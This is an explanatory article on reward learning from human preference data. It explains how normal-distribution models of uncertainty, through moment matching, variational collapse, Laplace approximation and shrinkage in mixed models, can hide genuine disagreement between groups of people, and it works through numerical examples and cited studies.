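# When Parametric Uncertainty Models Hide Disagreement in Learned Human Values

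## Uncertainty about a reward versus disagreement between people

Reward learning uses people's judgments, usually choices between two options, to estimate what they want. It produces a reward (economists say utility), a number for how good someone considers an outcome or a response. Chatbot developers use learned rewards to train language models on human feedback, and roboticists use them for tasks that are hard to score by formula. The estimates are uncertain, and many methods express this uncertainty with a single-peaked distribution, very often the normal distribution, or bell curve.

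Suppose half the users of a news-summarising assistant want summaries of about 300 words and the other half want about 60. A learner that models the preferred length with a bell curve will centre it on 180 words, with a standard deviation of 120. It will therefore favour medium-length summaries, which no user wanted, and treat the disagreement as uncertainty. Real data show similar splits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs of chatbot answers on which human annotators disagreed. In one pair, both answers discussed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. Length was a cause of the disagreement in 38% of such cases from one dataset and 44% from another. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use nearly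 the same example and attribute the problem to the "unimodal" assumption that all the judgments come from a single reward function.

"Give or take" could mean that the learner has not yet learned which length people want, or that people want different lengths. Collecting more votes helps only in the first case.

### How choices become rewards

A person sees two responses, A and B, and picks one. To get from picks to numbers, the learner needs a model of how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to its formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952:

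$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Learning uses the formula in reverse to infer that difference from votes. If 73% of votes go to A, the fitted difference is about 1, and if the votes split evenly, it is 0. In a chatbot's reward model, a neural network takes in the prompt and a response and returns r, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

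An older model starts from the person's perception. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that the excellence someone sees in, say, a specimen of handwriting fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a usual value, and that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The person picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment. In modern notation,

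$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\, s_A s_B}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s_A and s_B are the sizes of the fluctuations, and ρ is their correlation. With both sizes equal to 1 and no correlation, a reward difference of 1 gives Φ(0.71), about 0.76. The two models are close relatives. Both add random noise to each reward before the person chooses, as Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain: normal noise leads to Thurstone's formula, and noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with one peak, leads to Bradley-Terry.

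Thurstone also saw that the normal curve might not fit a group. When one observer judges the same pair hundreds of times, the fluctuations are normal by definition, because Thurstone spaces the scale to make them so. When each member of a group judges the pair once, normality is an assumption about people, which Thurstone considered safe only if the group is "not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen.

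### Three distributions that share the name "uncertainty"

Epistemic uncertainty is the learner's lack of knowledge, and it shrinks as data accumulate. If four votes on long against short summaries split evenly, a learner that started with a uniform prior over the share of votes for "long" should give 90% probability to a share between 0.19 and 0.81. In a Bradley-Terry model, that range corresponds to a reward difference between −1.45 and 1.45. After 400 evenly split votes, the range for the reward difference narrows to roughly −0.16 to 0.16.

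Response noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and took the same side in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. An overall rate of 68% would result if everyone picked their real favourite four times in five, independently on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Carelessness explains only part of such noise. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates lapses of attention from forced choices, in which a rater finds more than one option reasonable but the form accepts only one.

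Disagreement is the lasting spread of rewards across people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, have a notation that keeps it apart from response noise. A user of type β attaches to option x the value u(x; β) + ξ, where u is that user's steady reward and ξ is fresh noise at each answer. The dataset records neither part. If each vote comes from a randomly drawn user, the share of votes for A estimates

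$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\sigma\big(u(A;\beta)-u(B;\beta)\big)\big]$$

which is an average over users of their individual choice probabilities.

An even split can therefore come about in quite different ways:

| What is going on | Reward of long minus short | How the even split arises |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | 1 for everybody | Four votes come out two–two about 23% of the time |
| Undecided people | 0 for everybody | Each person picks at random |
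| Two camps | +3 for half, −3 for half | Each camp votes its own way about 95% of the time, and the camps cancel |

With unlimited votes, the uncertainty in the top row disappears and the share for "long" rises to 73%. In the other two cases, the share stays at 50%. A single vote drawn from an even split has variance 0.25, which is the sum of the variation between people and the variation within a person. These parts are 0 and 0.25 for the undecided population, and about 0.205 and 0.045 for the two camps. If each person casts only one anonymous vote, we can estimate the total but not its parts, so we can't tell the two populations apart.

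In economics, random utility models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, can describe either a population of people with fixed but differing preferences or one person whose preferences vary at random, as both *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) and *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) point out. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. This includes both the annotator's identity and the normally distributed noise within one person in Thurstone's model. The paper also proves that a Bradley-Terry learner facing hidden context ranks options by a voting score called the Borda count, which need not match the ranking by average reward.

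Machine learning vocabulary makes the confusion easier. Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into epistemic and "aleatoric", the latter meaning randomness that no amount of data removes, and they count both response noise and disagreement as aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, states the standard assumption that one deterministic reward function underlies all the choices and that all randomness comes from the act of choosing. Under that assumption, the two camps look exactly like people who do not care about length.

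### Families, modes and mixtures

A parametric family is a set of distributions, each determined by a few numbers. The mean and variance determine a normal distribution, so a learner restricted to the normal family can shift the curve or change its width but cannot give it a second peak. A mode is a peak of a distribution, a value more probable than its neighbours. Distributions with one mode are unimodal, and those with several are multimodal.

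A mixture is the distribution that results from drawing a group at random and then drawing a value from that group's own distribution. With weights w and 1 − w for two groups, its density is

$$f(x)=w\,f_1(x)+(1-w)\,f_2(x)$$

A draw from the mixture lands near 300 words or near 60, whereas averaging the groups' wishes gives 180. A mixture can also model choices. In a Bradley-Terry mixture, each group has its own rewards, and the probability of choosing A is the weighted average of the groups' probabilities.

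A parametric distribution can have more than one peak. For example, a mixture of two normal distributions has five parameters (two means, two variances and a weight) and can have two peaks, though it has only one when the two groups' wishes are close together. In the summary example, the camps are hidden because the chosen family of distributions cannot represent them.

### Five places where a single peak can enter

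A reward-learning system may assume a single-peaked distribution for its noise model, its prior, its approximation of the posterior, the population of people it models, or the output of its reward model. Some of these assumptions do more harm than others.

Thurstone and Bradley-Terry differ in the noise model, which is probably the least worrying of the five. Here, a single peak describes how one person's answers vary around that person's own reward. It becomes a problem when the learner has no other way to represent differences between people, because the learner then treats those differences as noise.

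The prior is the learner's belief before it sees any data. One popular choice is the Gaussian process, a distribution over whole reward functions under which the rewards of any finite set of options are jointly normal. Under this prior, the belief about the reward at each length has a single peak, but the reward function may still have two, one at 60 words and one at 300, if a single user likes both lengths. Statisticians call forming a prior from an expert's stated judgments prior elicitation, and the same question about the prior's shape arises there.

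Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the updated belief, which seldom has a convenient formula. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), whose method learns from comparisons of pairs of trajectories, uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its highest point and matching its curvature there. If the true posterior had two peaks, this would describe one and drop the other. But in the simplest models, which combine a Gaussian process prior with Bradley-Terry or Thurstone choices, the logarithm of the posterior is concave, so the exact posterior has only one peak. When two evenly matched camps disagree, more votes just narrow that peak around a tie. A better approximation would not recover the camps, because these models do not represent them.

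When a model assumes a distribution over the population, a single peak is a direct claim about people. According to Aouad and colleagues, the standard model in economics is the Gaussian mixed logit, in which each person's tastes come from a normal distribution and each person then chooses by Bradley-Terry. If the reward difference between long and short is normal across users with mean 0, the votes split evenly, just as they do with two camps. But the normal population is densest at indifference, where the two camps leave a gap. The log-normal and gamma distributions in *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) are more restrictive. They describe how strength of preference varies and allow only positive values, so people can differ in how strongly they prefer A to B but not in which they prefer. The model can then fit an even split only by treating A and B as equally good.

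Siththaranjan and colleagues train a Gaussian reward model, which returns a mean and a variance for each response instead of one score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) includes this design among its standard points of comparison. The training formula is Thurstone's with zero correlation, but the variance here represents hidden context, including differences between annotators, and Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that it need not vanish even with infinite data. *RewardUQ* also covers ensembles, in which several copies of a scoring component each produce a reward, and the mean and standard deviation of those rewards become the estimate and its uncertainty. That standard deviation is meant to reflect limited data, so two systems can report the same mean and spread for a response even though the spread represents something different in each. A mean and a spread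 also can't show that annotators split into two groups, which is one reason for output formats that allow several peaks, such as the one in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

A Gaussian in one of these places need not make the others Gaussian. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial, for example, a Gaussian process prior combined with normal noise yields a skewed posterior, so the Laplace approximation is a further assumption. Thurstone's noise is also compatible with a population split into two camps, where each person's judgments vary normally around their own reward. Poddar and colleagues make each user's reward depend on a hidden variable z, which the system infers from that user's answers. Even if z is normally distributed across users, the rewards will form two clusters if the reward function switches sharply from "long is good" to "short is good" as z crosses zero. When a method is described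 as Gaussian, one therefore has to check which quantity has that distribution.

### Two peaks without two camps

The reverse mistake is to see two peaks and infer two groups of people. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes experts who must state their beliefs about a new drug's effect before a trial. The drug may not work, and a single-peaked curve centred on an optimistic estimate can leave too little probability near zero. A mixture of two distributions can correct this. In one example, the experts agreed on a 40% chance of no true benefit, so the prior for patients' response to the drug gives 40% weight to the response expected on placebo and 60% to the response expected if the drug works. One person who was unsure whether the drug works could hold this entire prior, and neither part represents a separate group of experts.

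The same thing happens when a learner that models both camps is applied to a new user of its summaries. Before the user answers anything, the learner's belief about that person's reward difference has equal peaks at +3 and −3. This is epistemic uncertainty about one individual, although its shape comes from disagreement in the population. If the user picks the long summary once, the probability that they belong to the +3 camp rises from 50% to about 95%. A second such pick, on another article with the same reward gap, raises it above 99%. The belief about this user then has practically one peak, while the population still has two.

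## What happens when one bell curve is fitted to two groups

Suppose that 40% of the news assistant's users lean towards short summaries and 60% towards long ones. Let x be a user's reward for the long version minus their reward for the short one, so that users with a positive x prefer long. In the smaller group, x is normal with mean −2 and variance 1. In the larger group, it is normal with mean 1 and variance 2. Across all users, the density is

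$$f(x)=0.4\,N(x;-2,1)+0.6\,N(x;1,2)$$

where N(x; m, v) is the normal density with mean m and variance v. The density has peaks near −1.8 and 0.9, with heights of 0.180 and 0.171, and a trough of about 0.15 near −0.4. Assume for now that a learner observes x itself, without noise, for a large sample of users, and describes the sample with a single normal distribution.

### Matching the mean and the variance

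The usual way to choose the normal distribution is maximum likelihood, which picks the one that makes the observed values most probable. With a large sample, this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution q stands in for the true distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p\log\frac{p}{q}=\int p\log p-\int p\log q$$

The first term does not involve q. The divergence is therefore smallest when the average of log q over the population is largest, and the sample version of that average is the log-likelihood per observation. If q is normal with mean m and variance s², and p has mean μ and variance V, then

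$$\int p\log q=-\tfrac12\log(2\pi s^2)-\frac{V+(\mu-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

The expression depends on p only through its mean μ and variance V. It is largest at m = μ and s² = V, so the best-fitting normal distribution has the same mean and variance as the population. Statisticians call this moment matching. Populations with the same mean and variance therefore get the same curve, however many groups they contain.

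In the example, the mean is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. Variation within the groups contributes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 to the variance, and the distance between their centres contributes 0.4 × 1.8² + 0.6 × 1.2² = 2.16, for a total of 3.76. More than half of the fitted curve's variance is therefore disagreement between the groups, but it appears only as extra width in the curve.

The fitted curve peaks at −0.2 with a height of about 0.21. The true density there is 0.15, close to the bottom of the trough, so the fit overstates the density of nearly indifferent users by more than a third. The fit is more accurate on other features. For example, it implies that 46% of users prefer long summaries, and the true share is 47%. The fit misses the two peaks because it assumes a bell curve. Elicitation methods that leave the shape open can recover both peaks of this density from seven answers.

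### Fits that keep only one side

Moment matching requires averages over p. If p is a posterior that the learner can evaluate only up to a constant, those averages are expensive. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) points to this difficulty in explaining why variational inference, a common way of approximating posteriors, minimises the divergence in the reverse direction:

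$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\int q\log\frac{q}{p}$$

KL(q‖p) averages over q, the approximation, which is easy to sample from. Swapping the two distributions changes which errors increase the divergence most. KL(p‖q) becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to a place where many people are. KL(q‖p) becomes very large if q gives probability to a place where hardly anyone is, but leaving a group out adds little to it.

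The two summary-length camps from the opening example show how large the difference can be. Let half the users want about 60 words and half about 300, with a standard deviation of 20 words inside each camp. Two candidate curves then score as follows (lower is better):

| Fitted normal distribution | KL(p‖q), as in maximum likelihood | KL(q‖p), as in variational inference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 180, standard deviation 122 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
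| Mean 60, standard deviation 20 | 35 | 0.69 |

Both fitting methods hide the disagreement. Maximum likelihood produces the wide curve, which averages the two camps into the middle. Variational inference produces the narrow one, which describes one camp accurately and omits the other, for a penalty of only log 2, or 0.69.

This collapse onto one side requires well-separated groups. In the 40/60 density the groups overlap, and the broad curve with variance 3.76 has the lower divergence in the reverse direction too, about 0.05 against 0.29 for a curve laid over the larger group. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, found the same dependence on distance when fitting to equal mixtures of two round normal clouds with unit variance and centres at (−m, −m) and (m, m). Collapse was prominent at m = 3, where the fit landed on one cloud or the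 other depending on its starting point.

Their method, mean-field variational inference, treats the coordinates of the distribution as independent but lets each have any shape, including one with two peaks. The fit still collapses onto one group. For example, one group might want short, informal summaries and the other long, formal ones. A fit with independent coordinates that covered both groups would also have to include people who want short, formal summaries, and no such people exist. Sheng and colleagues prove that as the groups move apart, the probability the best fit gives to one of them can become arbitrarily small, whatever algorithm finds the fit. When the groups do not overlap at all and each has independent coordinates, the best fit covers only the larger group.

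One remedy, from Sheng and colleagues, is to rotate the coordinates so that the line joining the two groups can become a single axis with two peaks. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies a schedule that first flattens the target distribution and then gradually restores it, and shows that a suitable schedule avoids collapse for a mixture of two normal distributions. However, that result uses an approximating family that can represent the mixture, which a single normal distribution cannot do.

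The Laplace approximation can represent only one peak of a posterior distribution. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it to a reward model trained on human comparisons. Ordinary training finds the most probable parameters. The method then approximates the training loss around that point with a quadratic, whose second derivatives form a matrix H. Since the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, the approximate posterior is normal, with the trained parameters as its mean and the inverse of H as its covariance. H is too large to compute for a whole language model, so Cercola and colleagues compute it only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters.

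For the 40/60 density, the Laplace approximation would be centered on the peak near −1.8 and have a variance of about 1.6. That peak is taller because the smaller group is more tightly bunched, so the approximation would describe the minority. It would estimate that 8% of users prefer long summaries, when the true share is 47%.

In practice, variational and Laplace methods mostly approximate posteriors, so they can erase disagreement only where a posterior contains it. One example is the two-peaked posterior for a new user. An approximation that covers only one peak would assign that user to a group without evidence. In other cases, the second peak carries no information. A model with two groups labelled 1 and 2 makes the same predictions if the labels are swapped, so its posterior has mirror-image peaks, and describing one of them is enough. According to Sheng and colleagues, this label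 switching is a frequent cause of mode collapse.

### More data, same shape

A prior that contains only normal distributions gives two-peaked ones zero probability, and more data cannot raise that probability. The posterior instead concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth, even if that candidate is far from it. After n observations, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of candidate q₁ to candidate q₂ is roughly n times the difference between their divergences from the truth, KL(p‖q₂) − KL(p‖q₁). If the difference is 0.01, a thousand observations multiply the odds in favour of q₁ by about 22,000. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that the posterior concentrates this way for a wide class of models and show how fast it happens.

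For the 40/60 density, the closest normal distribution has mean −0.2 and variance 3.76. A 95% interval for the mean extends about 0.38 to either side with 100 users, and about 0.04 with 10,000. More data thus narrows the uncertainty about the centre of a curve whose peak lies almost in the trough between the two groups. If the curve is then used as the starting belief about individual users, shrinkage pulls their estimates towards that peak.

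The reported certainty can also be wrong. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior of a wrong model still becomes normal around the closest candidate, but its width need not match the estimate's actual error. In their example, the model fixes the variance at 1 while the data have a different variance. If a learner fixed the variance at 1 for the 40/60 density, its 95% intervals for the mean would contain the true mean only about 69% of the time. Estimating the variance corrects these intervals, but the fitted curve still has one peak.

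A wrong family can also be harmless, depending on what one wants to know. The 2006 paper includes a regression model that assumes normal errors and still recovers the correct regression function when the errors are not normal. Likewise, a learner that needs only the average of x loses nothing by fitting a normal distribution. A wrong family becomes a problem when someone assumes that the width of the posterior covers every way the model could be mistaken. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Optimization for General Rewards*, Zhang, Ren and Peng (2026) distinguish "value uncertainty", which concerns predicted values within a fixed class of distributions, from "model uncertainty", which concerns the class itself, and observe that a Gaussian process measures only the first. They replace it with an infinite mixture of Gaussian processes. Their method optimises a quantity it measures with noise, so it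 does not deal with disagreement between people, but the distinction also applies to such disagreement.

### When two groups leave a single peak

An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ has two peaks if and only if their means differ by more than 2σ. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) give a short proof in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* and trace the result to 1904. A normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are less than 2σ apart, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and their sum has its peak there. If the means are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, which is then a trough.

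The means must be farther apart for the dip to be easy to notice. According to Schilling and colleagues, the trough is 36% lower than the peaks only when the means are about 3σ apart. Two peaks also require more separation when the groups differ in size, about 2.7σ for a 30/70 split with equal spreads. For the 40/60 density, their table of conditions implies a minimum distance of about 2.6. The actual distance is 3, which is enough for two peaks, but the trough is only 14% below the lower peak.

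Schilling and colleagues show that the combined heights of men and women have a single peak, even though height is the textbook example of a two-peaked distribution. In a survey of Americans aged 20 to 29, men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The averages would have to differ by about 6.1 inches to produce two peaks, but they differ by only 5.2. Two groups with clearly different averages can therefore produce a curve with one peak. A small sample from a single group can also appear to have two. A 1914 photograph of 175 male students lined up by height seems to show two peaks.

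Response noise makes two peaks harder still to see. Suppose that a learner observes each user's x plus independent normal noise with standard deviation τ. The group centres stay where they were, but each group's observed standard deviation grows from σ to √(σ² + τ²), so two equal groups now need centres more than

$$2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

apart. Groups with σ = 1 and centres 3 apart have a clear dip without noise, and lose it once τ exceeds about 1.12.

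In the 40/60 density, noise with variance 1 is enough to merge the two peaks into one broad peak near −0.65, not far from the trough in the true rewards. A plot of the observed data would then seem to support the single bell curve. This noise is modest compared with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model adds to a reward difference, which has a variance of about 3.3.

Asking each user the same question several times can make the two groups distinguishable again. If each user answers k times and the learner averages the answers, the noise variance falls from τ² to τ²/k. With σ = 1 and τ = 1.5, two equal groups must be 3.6 apart to show two peaks in single answers, but only 2.5 apart in averages of four. All of this assumes numerical answers. A choice between two summaries reveals only the sign of the noisy difference, so the learner has no curve in which to look for two peaks.

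### Gaussian beliefs in robot reward learning

Robots often learn a reward as a weighted sum of features, which means finding the vector of weights, w. For an arm that carries a cup of coffee, the features might be its distance from a laptop, its distance from a person and how upright it holds the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with ten simulated demonstrations in which the teacher neglects some of the features. They draw samples from the posterior over w with Metropolis-Hastings, a random-walk sampler, and fit a normal distribution to them. This is moment matching again, which they justify as giving the closest normal distribution in KL divergence.

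They choose a normal distribution because it is easy to edit. For features the teacher demonstrated well, they keep the fitted mean and covariance. They make the belief flat for neglected features and concentrate it near zero for irrelevant ones. The robot then asks the comparison questions it expects to reveal the most about w.

Replacing the original posterior with the fitted normal distribution, without any editing, lowered performance below that of the standard method. The full method, which includes the editing, beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. Merker and colleagues list the loss of the posterior's "higher-order structure" as a limitation.

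Neural networks have too many parameters for this kind of sampling. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a normal distribution over a small set of directions in which the network's parameters can move. After each answer, they update this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which keeps it normal by replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. Their method matched or beat four other ways of measuring a network's uncertainty on the number of answers needed and on how well confidence matched accuracy.

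A normal belief is a sensible choice for one consistent teacher. If the reward is linear in w and the prior is, say, uniform over a ball, the logarithm of the posterior is concave, as in the simplest Gaussian process models, so there is no separate second peak for the normal distribution to hide. This holds both for Bradley-Terry choices and for the usual model of demonstrations, in which the teacher is exponentially more likely to show a trajectory with a higher reward. Brunel (2026) proves in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* that such posteriors approach a normal distribution as data accumulate, provided that the model is correct, the data pin down the true parameter and that parameter lies inside the allowed region. The posterior can still be lopsided if there are few answers or the true weights are at the edge of the region, and this asymmetry is one form of the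 structure that Merker and colleagues give up. The concavity argument fails for neural networks, where the case for a normal belief rests more on results like those of Zhou and Biyik.

These studies also assume there is one reward to find. Zhou and Biyik set out to learn "the annotator's reward function", and Merker and colleagues write w* for the human's true weights. In Merker and colleagues' user study, all twelve participants received the same four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, so they had no reason to teach different preferences.

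In a household, one person might want the arm to bring the coffee within reach, and another might want it to keep its distance. If the robot pools their answers under a single set of weights w, the Metropolis-Hastings samples will form one cluster at a compromise. Pooling will already have hidden the disagreement, so fitting a normal distribution to the samples will hide nothing more. If the robot instead kept a belief about the weights of whoever is in the room, that belief could have a peak for each person, and fitting a normal distribution to its samples would hide those separate peaks.

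## How a normal population model pulls individuals toward the average

The news assistant could avoid such a compromise by estimating x, the reward for long minus short summaries, separately for every user. But most users answer only a few questions, so the learner has to fill the gaps with data from other users. Laird and Ware (1982) describe the usual way to do this, a two-stage model. The first stage describes every person's measurements with the same kind of equation. In the second, the parameters of that equation, called random effects, vary across people according to a population distribution. Hierarchical Bayes adds a prior on the population mean and variance, and mixed logit applies the same idea to choices. In all three, analysts usually assume a normal population distribution.

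### The shrinkage formula

Suppose a user gives n numerical answers, each equal to x plus independent normal noise with variance τ². Let ȳ be the average of the answers, and let the learner assume that x is normal across users with mean μ and variance V. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of this user's x is proportional to

$$\exp\left[-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2V}-\frac{n(\bar y-x)^2}{2\tau^2}\right]$$

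The exponent is quadratic in x, so the posterior is normal and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

$$\hat x=\mu+B(\bar y-\mu),\qquad B=\frac{V}{V+\tau^2/n}$$

The estimate lies a fraction B, called the shrinkage factor, of the way from the population mean to the user's own average, ȳ. B is small when answers are few or noisy, and approaches 1 as they accumulate. The estimate's average squared error is V(1 − B), the lowest possible when the population is normal. For other populations, the estimate is still the best one that is linear in ȳ, but a nonlinear one can do better.

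Two camps show how much better. Let half the users have x = 2 and half x = −2, so that μ = 0 and V = 4, and let each answer have noise variance 4. A user whose only answer is 2 gets a shrinkage factor of 1/2 and an estimate of 1.0. A learner that knows about the two groups instead works out which group the user probably belongs to. The log-odds in favour of the +2 group are

$$\frac{n\left[(\bar y+2)^2-(\bar y-2)^2\right]}{2\cdot 4}=n\bar y$$

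so its estimate is 2 tanh(nȳ/2), which here is 2 tanh(1), or about 1.52. No user has that reward either. It is the average of a belief that puts 88% on +2 and 12% on −2. The normal model's belief is a bell curve around 1.0 with variance 2, which gives a 24% chance that this user prefers short summaries, twice the correct figure.

| Answers per user | Normal model's estimate if they average 2 | Two-group estimate | Average squared error, normal model | Average squared error, two-group model |
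|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 0.24 | under 0.001 |

After sixteen answers the shrinkage factor is 0.94, and the assumed shape of the population hardly affects this user's estimate. The normal model's remaining error is mostly noise in the user's own average. The two-group model removes that noise only because everyone in a camp has exactly the same reward. If rewards within each camp had a variance of 1, the errors after sixteen answers would be about 0.24 for the normal model and 0.22 for the two-group model. The assumed shape matters most when a user has given enough answers to identify their camp but too few to estimate their reward precisely.

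When users give choices instead of numbers, the normal model can also place individuals too far from the average. Suppose the camps at +3 and −3 from the first example make Bradley-Terry choices, and the normal population model has the same variance, 9. After a user picks the long summary once, the normal model estimates x at 2.07 and the two-group model estimates it at 2.72. If the user picks the long summary all four times out of four, the normal model's estimate is 3.25, which is higher than any user's reward. Unanimous choices set no upper limit on x, so only the tail of the assumed distribution limits the estimate. Neural reward models that describe each user by a normally distributed variable also rely on an assumed population shape when they have few answers.

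### Why a histogram of estimates is a poor check

A histogram of every user's estimated x is a natural way to look for two camps, but it shows only one peak in the example with one answer per user. The normal model's estimates have centres at +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each camp. Because the centres are exactly two standard deviations apart, the estimates form a single flat-topped peak at zero, where no user's true x lies.

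Geert Verbeke and Emmanuel Lesaffre demonstrated the problem by simulation in 1996. Ghidey, Lesaffre and Verbeke, in *A note on the evaluation of triple-goal estimates in linear mixed models*, repeated the simulation with a design based on the weights of 54 infants, each measured up to seven times. They drew the infants' random effects from two equal groups centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 0.59, then fitted a model that assumed the effects were normally distributed. The estimated effects showed two peaks when the measurement noise had variance 0.33, but looked like a sample from one normal distribution when it had variance 15. A second kind of estimate, designed to reproduce the population's histogram, failed in the same way.

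Drikvandi, Verbeke and Molenberghs write in *Diagnosing Misspecification of the Random-Effects Distribution in Mixed Models* that the normality assumption often forces the predictions to look normal. In the simplest case, where all users give the same number of numerical answers, noise blurs the peaks in the histogram of users' raw averages, and the normal model does not restore them. It moves every average towards μ by the same proportion, so the histogram of estimates has the same shape as the histogram of raw averages. A two-group model moves each average towards the nearer group, which can bring the peaks back. Ghidey and colleagues found that such a model recovered the pattern better than the normal model at a noise variance of 9, but had no clear advantage at 16. When they fitted it to a normal population, the estimates were similar to those of the normal model.

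Drikvandi and colleagues replace the histogram with a formal test. For each possible value b of a person's random effect, they divide the probability of that person's answers given b by the probability of those answers under the assumed population distribution. They then average this ratio over people. If the assumed distribution fits, the average should be close to 1 at every b. In the example with camps at +2 and −2, the average is 1.02 at the camps and 0.98 at zero when each user answers once, which would be very hard to detect. With four answers each, the averages are 1.31 and 0.69. The test requires a correct model of how answers arise from rewards. In simulations with 10 or 15 yes-or-no answers per person, it detected skewed populations almost every time once there were 500 people.

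### What survives a wrong shape

Many quantities are not very sensitive to the shape of the population distribution. Verbeke and Lesaffre (1997) prove in *The effect of misspecifying the random effects distribution in linear mixed models* that, with enough data, a model of numerical outcomes that wrongly assumes a normal population still recovers the average effects and the variances, as in moment matching. Its standard errors need a correction, however.

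In *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011) argue more broadly that getting the shape wrong often does little harm, including for yes-or-no outcomes. It matters least for effects that one can estimate by comparing a person's answers with each other, such as how much adding a source link raises the news assistant's reward, if that effect is the same for everyone. It also matters fairly little for the effects of differences between people, the variance of the random effects, and the average squared error of individual predictions. In one simulation with a strongly skewed, heavy-tailed population, assuming normality raised the prediction error by about 5% with two answers per person and by about 20% with many. When the competing model had to estimate the shape from the data, the normal model did better with fewer than about ten answers per person.

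The first of two exceptions they name is the shape of the distribution of predictions. When they modelled high blood pressure in 1,378 women under four assumed distributions, the histogram of predicted effects changed with the assumption, but the estimated effects barely changed. The second exception is the intercept in models of yes-or-no outcomes, where some of the studies they review found biases of 20% or more. This matters for reward learning because the intercept in a choice model for the news assistant is the average of x across users, which is often the number a developer wants. The bias comes from lopsided populations, so a large majority facing a small, intense minority could cause it, but two equal and opposite camps would not.

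Litière, Alonso and Molenberghs are more pessimistic. They conclude that assuming the wrong shape for the population distribution can severely distort estimates, especially in models with several random effects. McCulloch and Neuhaus reran one of those simulations, in which the population had two isolated peaks. They argue that it was unrealistically extreme because a person one standard deviation above average on one random effect could have odds 59 million times higher than an average person's. In that setting, the median estimate was 2.87 for an effect whose true value was 2. With a more plausible variance, the median was 2.26, so the bias was much smaller but did not disappear.

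McCulloch and Neuhaus's reassurance also covers only data with repeated answers from each person, which many preference datasets lack. When each person gives only one numerical answer, a linear model with normal noise cannot separate their random effect from the noise.

### Errors for individual people

Averages over a population can hide large errors for some of its members. In *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024) simulated people from mixtures of two normal distributions and predicted each person's random effect twice, once assuming a normal population and once assuming a mixture. With count outcomes and a two-peaked population of 100 people, the normal model's average squared error was 69% higher than the mixture model's with five observations per person and 19% higher with forty.

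The results are more mixed for yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to preference data. With 200 people in two roughly equal groups, the normal model's error was 15% higher than the mixture model's at 20 answers per person and 13% higher at 80. The relative difference barely changed, although both models' errors became much smaller. In a skewed population of 100 people with 20 answers each, the normal model was more accurate. Vu and colleagues suspect that a mixture is hard to estimate from so little information.

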